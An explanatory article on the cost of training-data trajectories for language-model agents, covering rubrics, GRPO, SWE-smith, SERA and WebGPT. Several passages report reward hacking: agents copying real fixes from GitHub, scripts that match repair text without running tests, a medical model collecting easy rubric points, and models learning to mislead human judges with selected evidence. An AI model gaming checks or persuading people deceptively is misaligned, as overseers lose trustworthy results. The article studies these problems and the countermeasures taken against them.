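# Training language-model agents on open-ended tasks: the cost of trajectory data and the alternatives to a correct answer

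## What a trajectory is, and what changes when no answer is the right one

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools. The model writes text, calls a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the output, and continues until it delivers a result. Developers train agents largely on trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task: the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, what the tools returned, and the final output. Trajectories help only if a person or program can tell good attempts from bad ones, and how hard this is depends on the task.

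Some tasks are checkable, meaning that a program can mark the result right or wrong (papers usually say "verifiable"). Examples are code with tests and sums with known answers. Other tasks are open-ended, such as writing a research report, a travel plan or a consultant's slides. These can succeed in many ways, and no reference answer settles whether a given result is right. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Much of the work that people would like to hand to agents is hard to verify and so, by that rule, hard to train for. Training on it requires a substitute for the missing answer, and the substitutes differ considerably in cost and reliability.

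### Two attempts, step by step

*JudgeMix* (2026), a paper on selecting training data for agents, represents a trajectory as a sequence (q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …), where q is the user's request, each a is an action, and each o is the observation the environment returns. The table shows two invented trajectories side by side.

| | Market report | Bug fix |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Report on the German market for home heat pumps | The checkout page crashes when the basket is empty |
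| Step 1 | Plans sections on sales, makers, subsidies and outlook | Runs the tests; one fails |
| Step 2 | Searches for sales figures; ten snippets come back | Searches the code for the function behind the failing test |
| Step 3 | Opens two trade-association pages; their totals disagree | Reads the function, which divides by the number of items |
| Step 4 | Works out that one page counts shipments and the other installations | Adds a line to handle zero items |
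| Step 5 | Writes 2,000 words, with a source for each figure | Runs the tests again; all pass |

The left-hand column follows the pattern of a deep research agent, which searches over many steps and writes a long, cited report. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives its agent four kinds of action: think, call a tool, answer, and cite.

Checking the bug fix takes only a little computer time, but the report has no single correct answer to check against. Whether shipments or installations made the better headline figure depends on the reader, and two competent analysts could disagree about whether the outlook section was worth including. Length adds to the difficulty, because an agent's trajectory contains many decisions and a single verdict at the end has to cover them all. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents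 with the older way of training chat models, in which the episode ends after one response to one prompt.

### Imitation

The simpler way to use trajectories is to train a model to copy them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce chosen trajectories one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The trajectories often come from a stronger model, called the "teacher". *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 100,000 examples. The resulting agent averaged 44.8% on seven agent benchmarks, 3.9 points above the best earlier agent trained on open data.

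Teachers make mistakes, so developers commonly let the teacher attempt each task and keep only the attempts that pass a check, which is called rejection sampling. The check for a checkable task is a test suite or an answer key, but for an open-ended task there may be almost no check. When Shao and colleagues collected 16,000 trajectories from GPT-5 to start training their research agent, they discarded answers to short factual questions that did not match the known answer. Long-form questions had no known answer, and they filtered those trajectories only by format, so a well-formatted heat-pump report with the wrong sales total would have passed.

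SFT still has a practical advantage on such tasks. For a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training tasks. One of them pointed out that SFT needs only a single good trajectory, so it suits tasks where good attempts are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. However, SFT limits how well the model can perform, because copying a trajectory does not directly show whether another approach would have worked better.

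### Reinforcement learning and the group average

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, each attempt gets a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model this way on mathematics, code and logic without any SFT beforehand. A program set the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against test cases. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

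Their method was GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically of similar size, to predict how much reward to expect, and judges each attempt against that prediction. GRPO drops the second model. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and uses the group's own average as the yardstick:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

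Here r is the reward of one attempt, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group, and A, the "advantage", sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that attempt or away from it. Suppose an agent tries the checkout bug four times and one attempt passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If two attempts had passed, each pass would have got +1 and each failure −1, so a success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer in the group. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that, for pass/fail rewards, the advantage of a success equals the square root of the number of failures divided by the number of passes. In the standard version, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage, including the tokens of a search that found nothing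 useful.

If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model does not change. The same happens if all four pass, and in either case the compute used for the attempts is wasted. With a pass rate p and N attempts per group, the chance of getting at least one pass and one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N − p^N. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an extreme example in which the success rate is one in 10,000 and about 98.7% of groups of 128 produce no update.

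One remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to discard tasks on which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, and keep sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a task with pass rate p needs an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts to produce both a pass and a failure. That is 3 attempts when p is 50% and about 50 when it is 2%. For this reason, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%.

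### Rubrics and judges

The market report has no single correct answer, so its reward usually comes from a rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for one task. A judge, normally another language model, reads the result and decides how far it meets each criterion. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with rubrics, which had been used to test them. They note that a checkable task is a special case in which the rubric has one criterion, "matches the known answer".

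The rubric score is the sum of each criterion's weight times the judge's score on it, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Shao and colleagues have their judge score each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. A rubric for the heat-pump report might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Judgement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives annual sales with year and source | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Explains how subsidies affect demand | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
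| Presents a manufacturer's forecast as independent | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The products add up to 3.5 and the positive weights to 5, so the report scores 3.5/5, or 0.7. The third criterion can only subtract points because it describes a fault. The denominator excludes that criterion's weight, so a report that meets both positive criteria and avoids the fault scores 1. A report that has the fault and meets neither positive criterion scores below zero, unless the developer sets the minimum score at zero.

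GRPO can use these scores as readily as passes and failures. Four reports that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.141, which gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Graded scores help because four flawed reports can still score differently and so still provide a training signal. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 under a longer rubric would give the same advantages. If the judge would have ranked the reports differently on a second reading, these small differences may be noise, yet they affect training just as strongly. *RAR^2* (2026) therefore separates the variation in rubric scores into stable differences between responses and noise in the judgement of a single response. Test suites seldom have this problem, since they normally give the same result each time on the same code.

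A judge can also be wrong in a consistent direction, which is worse, because training will teach the model to exploit the error. Raising the reward without doing the task better is called reward hacking. It can happen even on checkable tasks, and Barber and Denain heard of models that looked up the fix in later versions of the code they were meant to repair. Guo and colleagues still trusted rules far more than learned scores. In the last RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, they used rewards from a model of human preferences only in the final 400 of 1,700 training steps, because they had found that longer use could lead to hacking. They also say that a dependable reward for writing is hard to build.

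*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a clear example from medicine. After rubric-based training, a small model's score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The paper attributes the drop to scoring by a weighted sum of criteria. A reminder to stay hydrated can add as many points as a correct decision about urgency and is far easier to produce, so the model collects the easy points. A language model, not a clinician, applied both sets of criteria, but judges from two model families, comparing the answers without a rubric, also preferred the untrained model.

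### What one good trajectory costs

Take a developer who wants trajectories for imitation and keeps only the attempts that pass some check. One kept trajectory costs

T/m + (R + V)/p

where T is the cost of making the task, m the number of kept trajectories it yields, R the cost of one attempt, V the cost of checking it, and p the share of attempts that pass. If a quarter pass, the developer pays for four attempts and four checks to get one keeper, hence the division by p. The formula is this reference's own bookkeeping and comes from no paper.

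The first term, T/m, can be small. *Orchard* (2026), an open framework for training agents, used a language model to write 192 tasks at an average of $4.90 each and obtained 561 trajectories for SFT, so T/m came to about $1.68. Commercial tasks cost more, and Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 each. R varies with the length of an attempt, which can run to thousands or even millions of tokens before any reward arrives (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*).

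The calculation is somewhat different for RL, because the model also learns from failed attempts. It depends on how many attempts are needed to get a group with differing scores, and developers spread T over many attempts at the same task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue from this in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that spending too little on T costs more than it saves. Their company, Mechanize, estimates that RL uses about $2,400 of compute per task. Mechanize builds such tasks, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that interest.

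Open-ended work raises T because somebody must decide, task by task, what a good result contains. Software can plant bugs in working code in bulk and use the existing tests to check the fixes, but no comparable method supplies the criteria for a market report. Models can draft these criteria, and Gunjal and colleagues used them to generate rubrics of 7 to 20 items. The rubrics worked better when the drafting model could see a reference answer, which is itself expensive to produce. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations graded with physician-written rubrics, training with rubrics drafted from a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics drafted without one and 34.8% for rubrics written by physicians. *VADE* (2026) also criticizes one earlier data set of research tasks because the same process wrote the tasks, reference answers and rubrics, with no independent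 check on the answers or rubrics.

V also rises, and the formula multiplies it by 1/p. If a quarter of attempts pass and running the tests costs one cent, checking adds four cents to each kept trajectory. If an expert instead spends an hour on each report at $60, checking adds $240, and expert grading can take several hours. A model judge costs less than an expert but more than a test run. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt in their RL runs and used rubrics of 7 to 20 items. Judging each item separately would take 112 to 320 verdicts each time a prompt came up.

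For the bug fix, the pass rate p depends only on the agent and the task, but for the report it also depends on the passing score the developer chooses. Of the four reports above, three pass if that score is 0.6 and one passes if it is 0.8, so raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 triples the second term of the formula without any change in the agent, the task or the reports. A different judge, or a rubric with other weights, would also change p. Reward hacking raises p, because more of a model's attempts pass as it learns what the judge scores highly. Each kept trajectory then looks cheaper, even if the reports are getting worse.

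## SWE-smith: making training data where a program can check the result

Math problems are among the cheapest to check. A competition problem usually has one final answer, and on AIME it is always a whole number from 0 to 999. The model puts its answer in a fixed place, and a program extracts it and compares it with the known one. Where answers can take several forms, the program first converts them to a standard form, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal. Once someone has supplied the correct answer, the program can mark a million attempts at almost no cost. But answer matching ignores the reasoning, so an attempt that reaches 204 through two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

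Answer matching also doesn't work for proofs, because a problem like "show that there are infinitely many primes" has no final answer to match. Proof checkers such as Lean check the proof itself. The author writes the theorem and the proof as code, and a small core program, the kernel, verifies that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Nobody has to read the argument, however long it is. The developer must still reject proofs that use Lean's placeholder for a missing step. Somebody must also check that the formal statement captures the intended theorem, since a model can correctly prove a badly translated one.

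Software tests are less exact than this. A test runs the code on particular inputs and compares the result with what the programmer expected, so it proves nothing about other inputs. But programmers have already written a huge number of tests for public projects, and developers can use them for free to make training data.

### Breaking working code

Until 2025, coding tasks were usually modelled on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from the history of public projects on GitHub. Each task pairs an issue (a user's report of a problem) with the pull request (a proposed code change) that resolved it. Few pull requests qualify, because the change must come with suitable tests, and getting an old version of a project to run takes considerable human work. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reversed the order by getting a project running first and then breaking it in hundreds of ways.

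Yang and colleagues gave an agent up to 100 steps to install the latest version of each project and run its tests. A person then spent about seven minutes checking the installation instructions and another minute on a script to read the test output. If more than 80% of the tests passed, they saved the project as a Docker image, a copy packaged with everything it needs to run. They did this for 128 popular Python repositories (a repository is a project's code with its history), excluding the 12 that SWE-bench uses. All tasks from one repository share an image, so the collection takes up 295 gigabytes. They estimate that SWE-bench's approach would have needed 50 to 150 terabytes.

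They then inserted bugs in four ways, one of which has two variants.

| Source of the bug | Candidates that broke a test | Tasks | Cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model inserts an error into a function | 56.0% | 17,887 | 0.38¢ |
| A model rewrites a function from its description, sometimes wrongly | 35.0% | 4,173 | 3.93¢ |
| A script alters the code, e.g. removes a loop or swaps an operator | 40.2% | 15,641 | 0 |
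| A model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 5.53¢ |
| A script combines several of these bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues applied each candidate bug, ran the test suite, and kept the bug only if at least one test that had passed now failed. They also dropped bugs that made the tests run for more than two minutes. About half of the candidates remained, giving 50,137 tasks. In the next stage, an agent has repaired a bug when the failed tests pass again.

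An agent also needs a description of the problem. A model received the bug, the code of one broken test and the test output, and wrote an issue in the style of a GitHub user. In a small trial, training on tasks with these issues worked about as well as using the original human ones (7.7% against 7.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-screened real issues). Yang and colleagues also tried giving the agent the failing test itself. More attempts passed the same kind of check, but the model trained on them scored slightly lower. It tried to reproduce the bug before fixing it on only 127 of the 500 issues, compared with 379 for the model trained on written issues.

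Finally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, tried to repair the bugs, with a limit of 75 steps and $2 per attempt. It made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, and 6,457 (36%) passed. Yang and colleagues had noticed that including many solutions to the same easy task made the trained model worse, so they kept at most three per task, which left 5,016 trajectories. After training to imitate these, Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, resolved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, 33.4 points more than before. This was the best result for an open model in April 2025, but newer ones have since scored much higher.

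### What the trajectories cost

The tasks cost $1,360 to make and took about 20 hours of one author's time. Creating the bugs cost $1,000, installing the repositories cost $160, and writing issues for 10,000 of the bugs cost $200. Writing issues for the rest, at the reported average of 2.54 cents each, would have brought the total to about $2,380, or roughly five cents a task.

These numbers fit into the cost formula from the previous section, T/m + (R + V)/p.

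| Term | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| T/m, task-making per trajectory | $0.27 | The full $1,360 spread over 5,016 trajectories |
| R, one attempt | At most $2.00 | The spending cap |
| V, one check | Close to zero | A short test run |
| p, share of attempts kept | 0.28 | 5,016 of 17,906 attempts |
| Total | At most $7.41 | 0.27 + 2.00/0.28 |

Here p is 0.28 instead of 0.36 because the limit of three per task also removed some passing attempts. The 20 hours of labour, at $60 an hour, would add 24 cents per kept trajectory. The true total is probably well below the maximum, since most attempts may not have reached the cap. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 of the published trajectories and estimated that running the model cost about $0.41 for each. Dividing by 0.28 gives about $1.47 per kept trajectory. This is likely too low, because they scaled the trajectories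 down to 32,000 tokens, but the cost is still a few dollars at most.

Attempts account for nearly all of this cost, so the pass rate matters far more than the price of a bug. Claude solved 58.6% of the tasks that a rating model called easy and 17.0% of those it called hard, so a trajectory for a hard task costs about 3.4 times as much in attempts. The extra spending brought little benefit in this case. When Yang and colleagues trained models on 500 trajectories at each of four levels of difficulty, the models scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, from easiest to hardest. The rating model agreed with human labels only about three-quarters of the time, which may have obscured a real difference.

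The cost of SWE-smith does not include writing the tests. Programmers had already written them over many years to protect their own projects, so SWE-smith could use them for free.

### From 50,000 tasks to 800,000

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a pipeline that builds on SWE-smith and similar projects and produced about 800,000 tasks across at least nine programming languages. The pipeline keeps a bug only if it makes existing tests fail and removing it makes them pass again. The resulting model scored about 71% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 40.2% for SWE-smith's model. The larger supply of tasks can explain only part of this improvement, because the newer model also trained on trillions of tokens of other material and went through RL.

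Injected bugs are not the problems that users report, but real bugs are harder to collect. In *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the tests before and after 102,582 real code changes and, with deliberately strict filters, kept only 2,308 as tasks, about one in 44. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made up for such losses by starting with 33.3 million pull requests. They narrowed those with a linked issue to about a million and had an agent build a running environment and a checking script for each. About three-quarters of the builds succeeded, and adding some pull requests without a linked issue brought the total to 807,693 tasks. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports over 100,000 environments in 12 languages, after better tools raised the share of successful builds from 16.5% to 57.2%. *GLM-5* (2026), on a general-purpose model from Zhipu AI, reports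 more than 10,000 environments in nine languages.

An agent that builds checks can also cheat. Chen and colleagues required each checking script to fail on the buggy code and pass on the repaired code. Some agents met this requirement with a script that searched the source file for the text of the repair and never ran the program. Such a script would reject a correct repair that was written differently and accept a broken one that contained the expected text. When Claude Opus 4.5 built the environments, 85.0% of its scripts met the requirement, but only 77.8% did so without this kind of shortcut. Chen and colleagues therefore added a model that inspects each script and sends bad ones back.

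The number of trajectories has grown as well. *SWE-Critix* (2026) draws on CoderForge-Preview, an open collection of 258,000 trajectories that an open model generated for 51,000 issues. Of those trajectories, 155,000 passed their tests, a rate of 60% compared with 36% for SWE-smith. The tasks differ, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but at an equal price per attempt the higher rate would cut the cost of each passing trajectory by 40%.

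Checkable data can still be expensive. For *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) spent $891,000 building 45,320 environments from real pull requests and another $576,000 on attempts and selection. This produced about 13,000 trajectories, at $113 each. The environments alone cost about $69 per trajectory, compared with 27 cents for all of SWE-smith's task-making. SWE-smith prepared 128 repositories and used each one hundreds of times, while Fu and colleagues covered 12,800 repositories and then discarded most of the environments as unsolvable or too easy, leaving about 9,000. Their 32-billion-parameter model reached 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Other developers can reuse the environments for RL, which would spread the cost further. But a cheap check lowers only V, and the cost of the task still depends on how much work it takes to get real software running.

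### What passing the tests leaves out

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, may reject a patch that passes every test. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 patches written by AI agents, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some of their rejections reflect personal taste or the artificial setting. After adjusting for this, METR found that roughly half of the test-passing AI patches would not be merged. Some broke project conventions or were needlessly long. Others damaged other parts of the code or failed to fix the problem.

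METR does not take this as proof of a basic limit on what agents can do, because human developers normally revise a patch after review and the agents could not. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The result still matters for training data, whichever model wrote the patches, because SWE-smith's filter would have accepted every patch that passed the tests, including those that maintainers rejected. A model that imitates the rejected patches learns their clumsy style along with the repair.

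Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests require implementation details that the task description never mentions, and others check so little that an incomplete solution passes. In an example of a lax test from Fu and colleagues, the program is supposed to check a full identifier, but the test passes code that checks only the first seven characters. In the cost formula, an overly strict test lowers p and wastes money on good attempts that are discarded. A lax test raises p and makes the data look cheaper than it is. Overly strict tests are probably less of a problem for injected bugs, since the original code passed the tests and the agent only has to restore the original behavior.

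Testing a patch cannot detect problems in how the agent produced it. Before RL for Qwen3-Coder-Next, the developers removed the obvious traces of the reference solution from each repository. During training, agents learned to reconnect the repository to GitHub or download its history and copy the real fix. A copied fix is correct and passes the tests, but the trajectory teaches nothing about finding bugs. The team blocked any command that combined a repository link with a download tool, but kept network access because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Manual inspection found that the cheating had practically stopped.

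KAT-Coder-V2.5 also scores the process. After the tests, it applies rules that remove cheating and unstable runs, then rates each trajectory on criteria such as how well the agent explored the code, whether it kept the patch small, and whether it was honest about what it had done. It also recovers some failed tasks. On tasks that no attempt had solved, hints about what to inspect raised the pass rate to about 20%. The model then wrote a new trajectory that reached the same verified patch without the hint. All of these steps add to V, and the ratings resemble the graded judgements that open-ended tasks need from the start.

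### SERA: training without running the tests

Shen and colleagues asked whether the tests were necessary. Their method, SERA, replaces them with a comparison between two attempts by the same teacher model.

In the first attempt, the teacher gets a randomly chosen function and a vague instruction that it has a certain type of problem, one of 51 on a list. The function may have no such problem. The teacher looks around, changes something, and produces a patch, P₁. It then writes a description of the change in the style of a pull request. In the second attempt, the teacher sees only this description and the original code, and tries to make the same change, which gives a second patch, P₂. The score is the share of the first patch's lines that reappear in the second:

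r = |P₁ ∩ P₂| / |P₁|

If the first patch changes ten lines and the second contains six of them, r is 0.6. Shen and colleagues call a trajectory "hard-verified" when r is 1 and "soft-verified" when r is between 0 and 1. Even "hard-verified" means only that the teacher reproduced every line its first patch changed. That patch may be wrong, since no tests have confirmed that either one works. But because the method doesn't need tests, it works on any repository.

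They then trained models on second attempts selected at different thresholds of r, from 0, which keeps every attempt, to 1. With up to 7,400 trajectories, the threshold made no clear difference. Models trained on first attempts, which have no reference patch to match, did about as well. So they trained their main model, SERA-32B, on about 25,000 second attempts without filtering them by r. It resolved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified with a context of 32,000 tokens and 54.2% with 64,000. Data and training together cost about $2,000.

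They did use overlap for models specialized in a single repository. Each model was trained on 3,000 second attempts with r of at least 0.5 and 5,000 first attempts filtered by length, and cost about $1,300. On issues from Django, a web framework, the specialized model scored 52.2% and its much larger teacher scored 51.2%. On SymPy, a mathematics library, the specialized model scored 51.1% and the teacher 48.9%. Both differences are within the noise, and the teacher did better on a third repository, Sphinx.

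Shen and colleagues calculate that SERA matches SWE-smith's best score in their comparison, 32.6%, for $60 instead of $3,395, which makes it 57 times cheaper. This figure needs some care because SERA trained a newer base model, which already scored 24.4% before any of this training, and used a teacher that costs far less to run than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The $60 is also an extrapolation, since the smallest run in that series cost $75. In a closer comparison, with the same teacher, the same base model and 4,776 trajectories each, SERA scored 30.0% and SWE-smith 25.3%. But this version of SERA was restricted to trajectories with r equal to 1, so its advantage reflects the kind of task more than the looser check.

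In the formula, SERA removes almost all of V and brings p close to 1, because it discards hardly any attempts. Shen and colleagues estimate that a trajectory costs between 9 and 19 cents, including training. A developer who trains only on second attempts must also pay for the first ones, which makes the cost per trajectory somewhat higher.

Shen and colleagues suggest that unchecked trajectories teach so well because a model at this stage mostly learns to find its way around a codebase and turn an intention into an edit, and a failed attempt can demonstrate both. Another of their experiments supports this. When they removed the teacher's reasoning from the trajectories and left only the tool calls, the trained model's score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%, a much larger effect than any change of threshold had. They add that correct code may start to matter once a model has mastered these skills,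 but they could not test this at their scale. Their statistical test also came fairly close to finding a difference between thresholds (p = 0.066, where 0.05 is the usual cut-off), with only three runs per setting. A threshold of zero admits good trajectories as well as bad ones, so the experiment does not show that failures alone would be enough.

*Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) suggests the opposite. For agents that work at the command line, it compares training on trajectories whose outcomes a program had checked with training on trajectories that GPT-5.1 had read and judged successful. The program-checked trajectories produced the better model at all four sizes tested (1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 trajectories), and the gap was widest in the smaller sets. The two studies used different base models and tasks, so their results don't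 directly contradict each other. One possible explanation is that a judge can favour attempts that look convincing. This could leave a worse set than no selection at all, but the comparison did not include an unselected set.

For imitation, a rough check may be enough when the teacher is strong and the student still has basic skills to learn. This makes the format-only filter that Shao and colleagues used on their long research reports seem less risky. RL needs an exact check because of reward hacking. If r were the reward, an agent could raise it by adding every line that might plausibly appear in the reference patch, since the formula has no penalty for extra lines. Evaluation also needs an exact check. Shen and colleagues relied on the tests in SWE-bench Verified to show that their training data did not need tests.

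## WebGPT: people demonstrate and compare web research

SWE-smith could rely on tests that programmers had already written. No such tests exist for the questions on Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of things like why society treats certain words as bad. In December 2021, OpenAI presented WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a model that researched these questions on the web, with people providing all the supervision. It was based on GPT-3, a 2020 language model whose largest version has 175 billion parameters. Current research agents are far more capable, but few papers describe human supervision of an agent so fully.

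### A browser made of text

GPT-3 could only read and write text, so Nakano and colleagues built a text-only browser. At each step, the model received the question, part of the current page and a summary of its past actions, which was its only memory of earlier steps. It replied with a single command, such as searching with Bing, following a link, finding a phrase, scrolling, going back, quoting a passage or stopping. In the main tests, it could take up to 100 actions per question.

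The quote command saved a passage along with the page's title and domain, but only if the passage matched text on the page, so the model could not invent a quotation. After browsing, the model received the question and the saved quotations and wrote an answer with numbered references. For the question about bad words, the best model saved five passages from three pages, including a public-radio interview with a cognitive scientist. To stop the model from copying existing answers, the browser removed links to Reddit and Quora and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or its reference answer.

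### Demonstrations and comparisons

GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands without training, so people had to demonstrate them. Contractors answered questions in a graphical version of the same browser, with essentially the same information and actions as the model. They produced 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each. Nakano and colleagues then trained the model to imitate these demonstrations by SFT, which they call behaviour cloning.

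Contractors also made 21,548 comparisons, which took about ten minutes each. In each comparison, they read two answers to the same question, with their quotations, and decided which was better. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and then gave an overall verdict. Unsupported claims were the most important consideration, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question at all.

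This is why the model had to collect quotations. They let a labeller check only whether each claim had a reliable source or was common knowledge, instead of researching each question independently, which is slow and leaves much to personal judgement. Two labellers also saw the same evidence, which made them more likely to agree. T in the cost formula was close to zero, because the same instructions served for every question, so nobody had to write separate rubrics, and the questions came free from Reddit.

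Labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. If all labellers were equally accurate and judged independently, 73% agreement would mean that each picked the better answer about 84% of the time. The judgements came from only 56 contractors, most with university degrees, and the five most active supplied about half of the data.

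Nakano and colleagues trained only on the final verdict of each comparison, and they merged "much better" with "better", so ten minutes of reading produced a single label of better, worse or equal. They tried training on some of the detailed ratings, but this did not significantly improve the results.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

The comparisons trained a reward model, a second language model that reads a question and an answer with its references and outputs a score, r. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a labeller will prefer answer A to answer B:

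P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is 73%. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's choice, so it is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce these penalties over about 16,000 comparisons. A tie counts as half a win for each side. Nakano and colleagues kept the other 5,500 comparisons for evaluation.

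The reward model can score new answers without further human work, and Nakano and colleagues used it in two ways. In best-of-64, the imitation model answers a question 64 times, and the user sees the answer that the reward model scores highest. They call this rejection sampling, but here it is used only to select answers when the model is in use, not to train it. They also tried RL with PPO, where the reward was the score of the final answer minus a penalty for drifting from the imitation model. They added the penalty to limit reward hacking.

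### What the comparisons added

| Comparison | Share of preferences |
|---|---|
| Best-of-64 against the human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best-of-64 against the top-voted Reddit answers | 69% |
| Best-of-64 against imitation alone | 68% |
| RL against imitation alone | 58% |

A perfect imitator's answers would be as good as the demonstrators' and would win half of the comparisons with them. Nakano and colleagues therefore took the 56% win rate as a sign that human comparisons were essential, though they acknowledged that an imitator might also exceed 50% if it behaved more consistently than the people it copied. However, the judges followed the same procedure as in the training data, so the reward model had learned to predict this kind of judgment.

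For the comparison with Reddit, Nakano and colleagues hired new contractors, gave them minimal instructions and removed the references from the model's answers. The contractors preferred the model's answers 69% of the time, but the researchers trusted this result less than the comparison with human demonstrators, because judges have trouble checking facts without references and many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort answers.

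RL may have done worse than best-of-64 partly because an agent with 64 attempts can visit many more websites, and the reward model then scores the answers based on what each attempt found. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-n, so it may have been more likely to overrate the unfamiliar answers that RL produced. Combining RL with best-of-64 brought little further benefit.

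The reward model's scores also allow a rough comparison with collecting more demonstrations. The 68% preference for best-of-64 corresponds to a lead of 0.75 points, and a 58% preference to a lead of 0.32. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the imitation model's score by only about 0.13, enough to win about 53% of comparisons with the earlier version. If that trend continued, matching best-of-64 would take nearly six doublings, or over 50 times as many demonstrations. But best-of-64 needs 64 attempts at every question for as long as the system is in use.

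### What a quotation cannot settle

A quotation shows that some page supports a claim, but other pages may contradict it. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure rewards a model for picking passages that labellers will find convincing, even when these misrepresent the overall evidence. They already saw signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted a question's assumptions. In a small test with 60 questions about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, it seemed to make more errors when the question assumed the false belief. In its announcement, OpenAI predicted that citations would eventually stop being enough, because a sufficiently capable model would cherry-pick its sources. It hoped that debate, in which models look for evidence on both sides, would help.

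A later experiment supports this concern. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model that imitated human evaluations. People then had three minutes to judge each answer. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41.0% of the earlier answers and 65.1% of the later ones. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. WebGPT's quote command prevents the model from inventing evidence, but the model can still quote selectively. WebGPT's labellers also had more time, so the effect may not be the same size for WebGPT.

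Readers may also prefer answers simply because they contain citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing AI search tools on their own questions, and answers with more citations tended to win. In a sample of about 800 conversations, irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.273) were associated with higher preference almost as strongly as supporting ones (0.285). These are correlations, and expert judges may behave differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé et al., 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons that researchers made between scientific answers, controlling for length and content. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in its citation count relative to its rival's. The researchers did slightly prefer answers with a wider range of sources.

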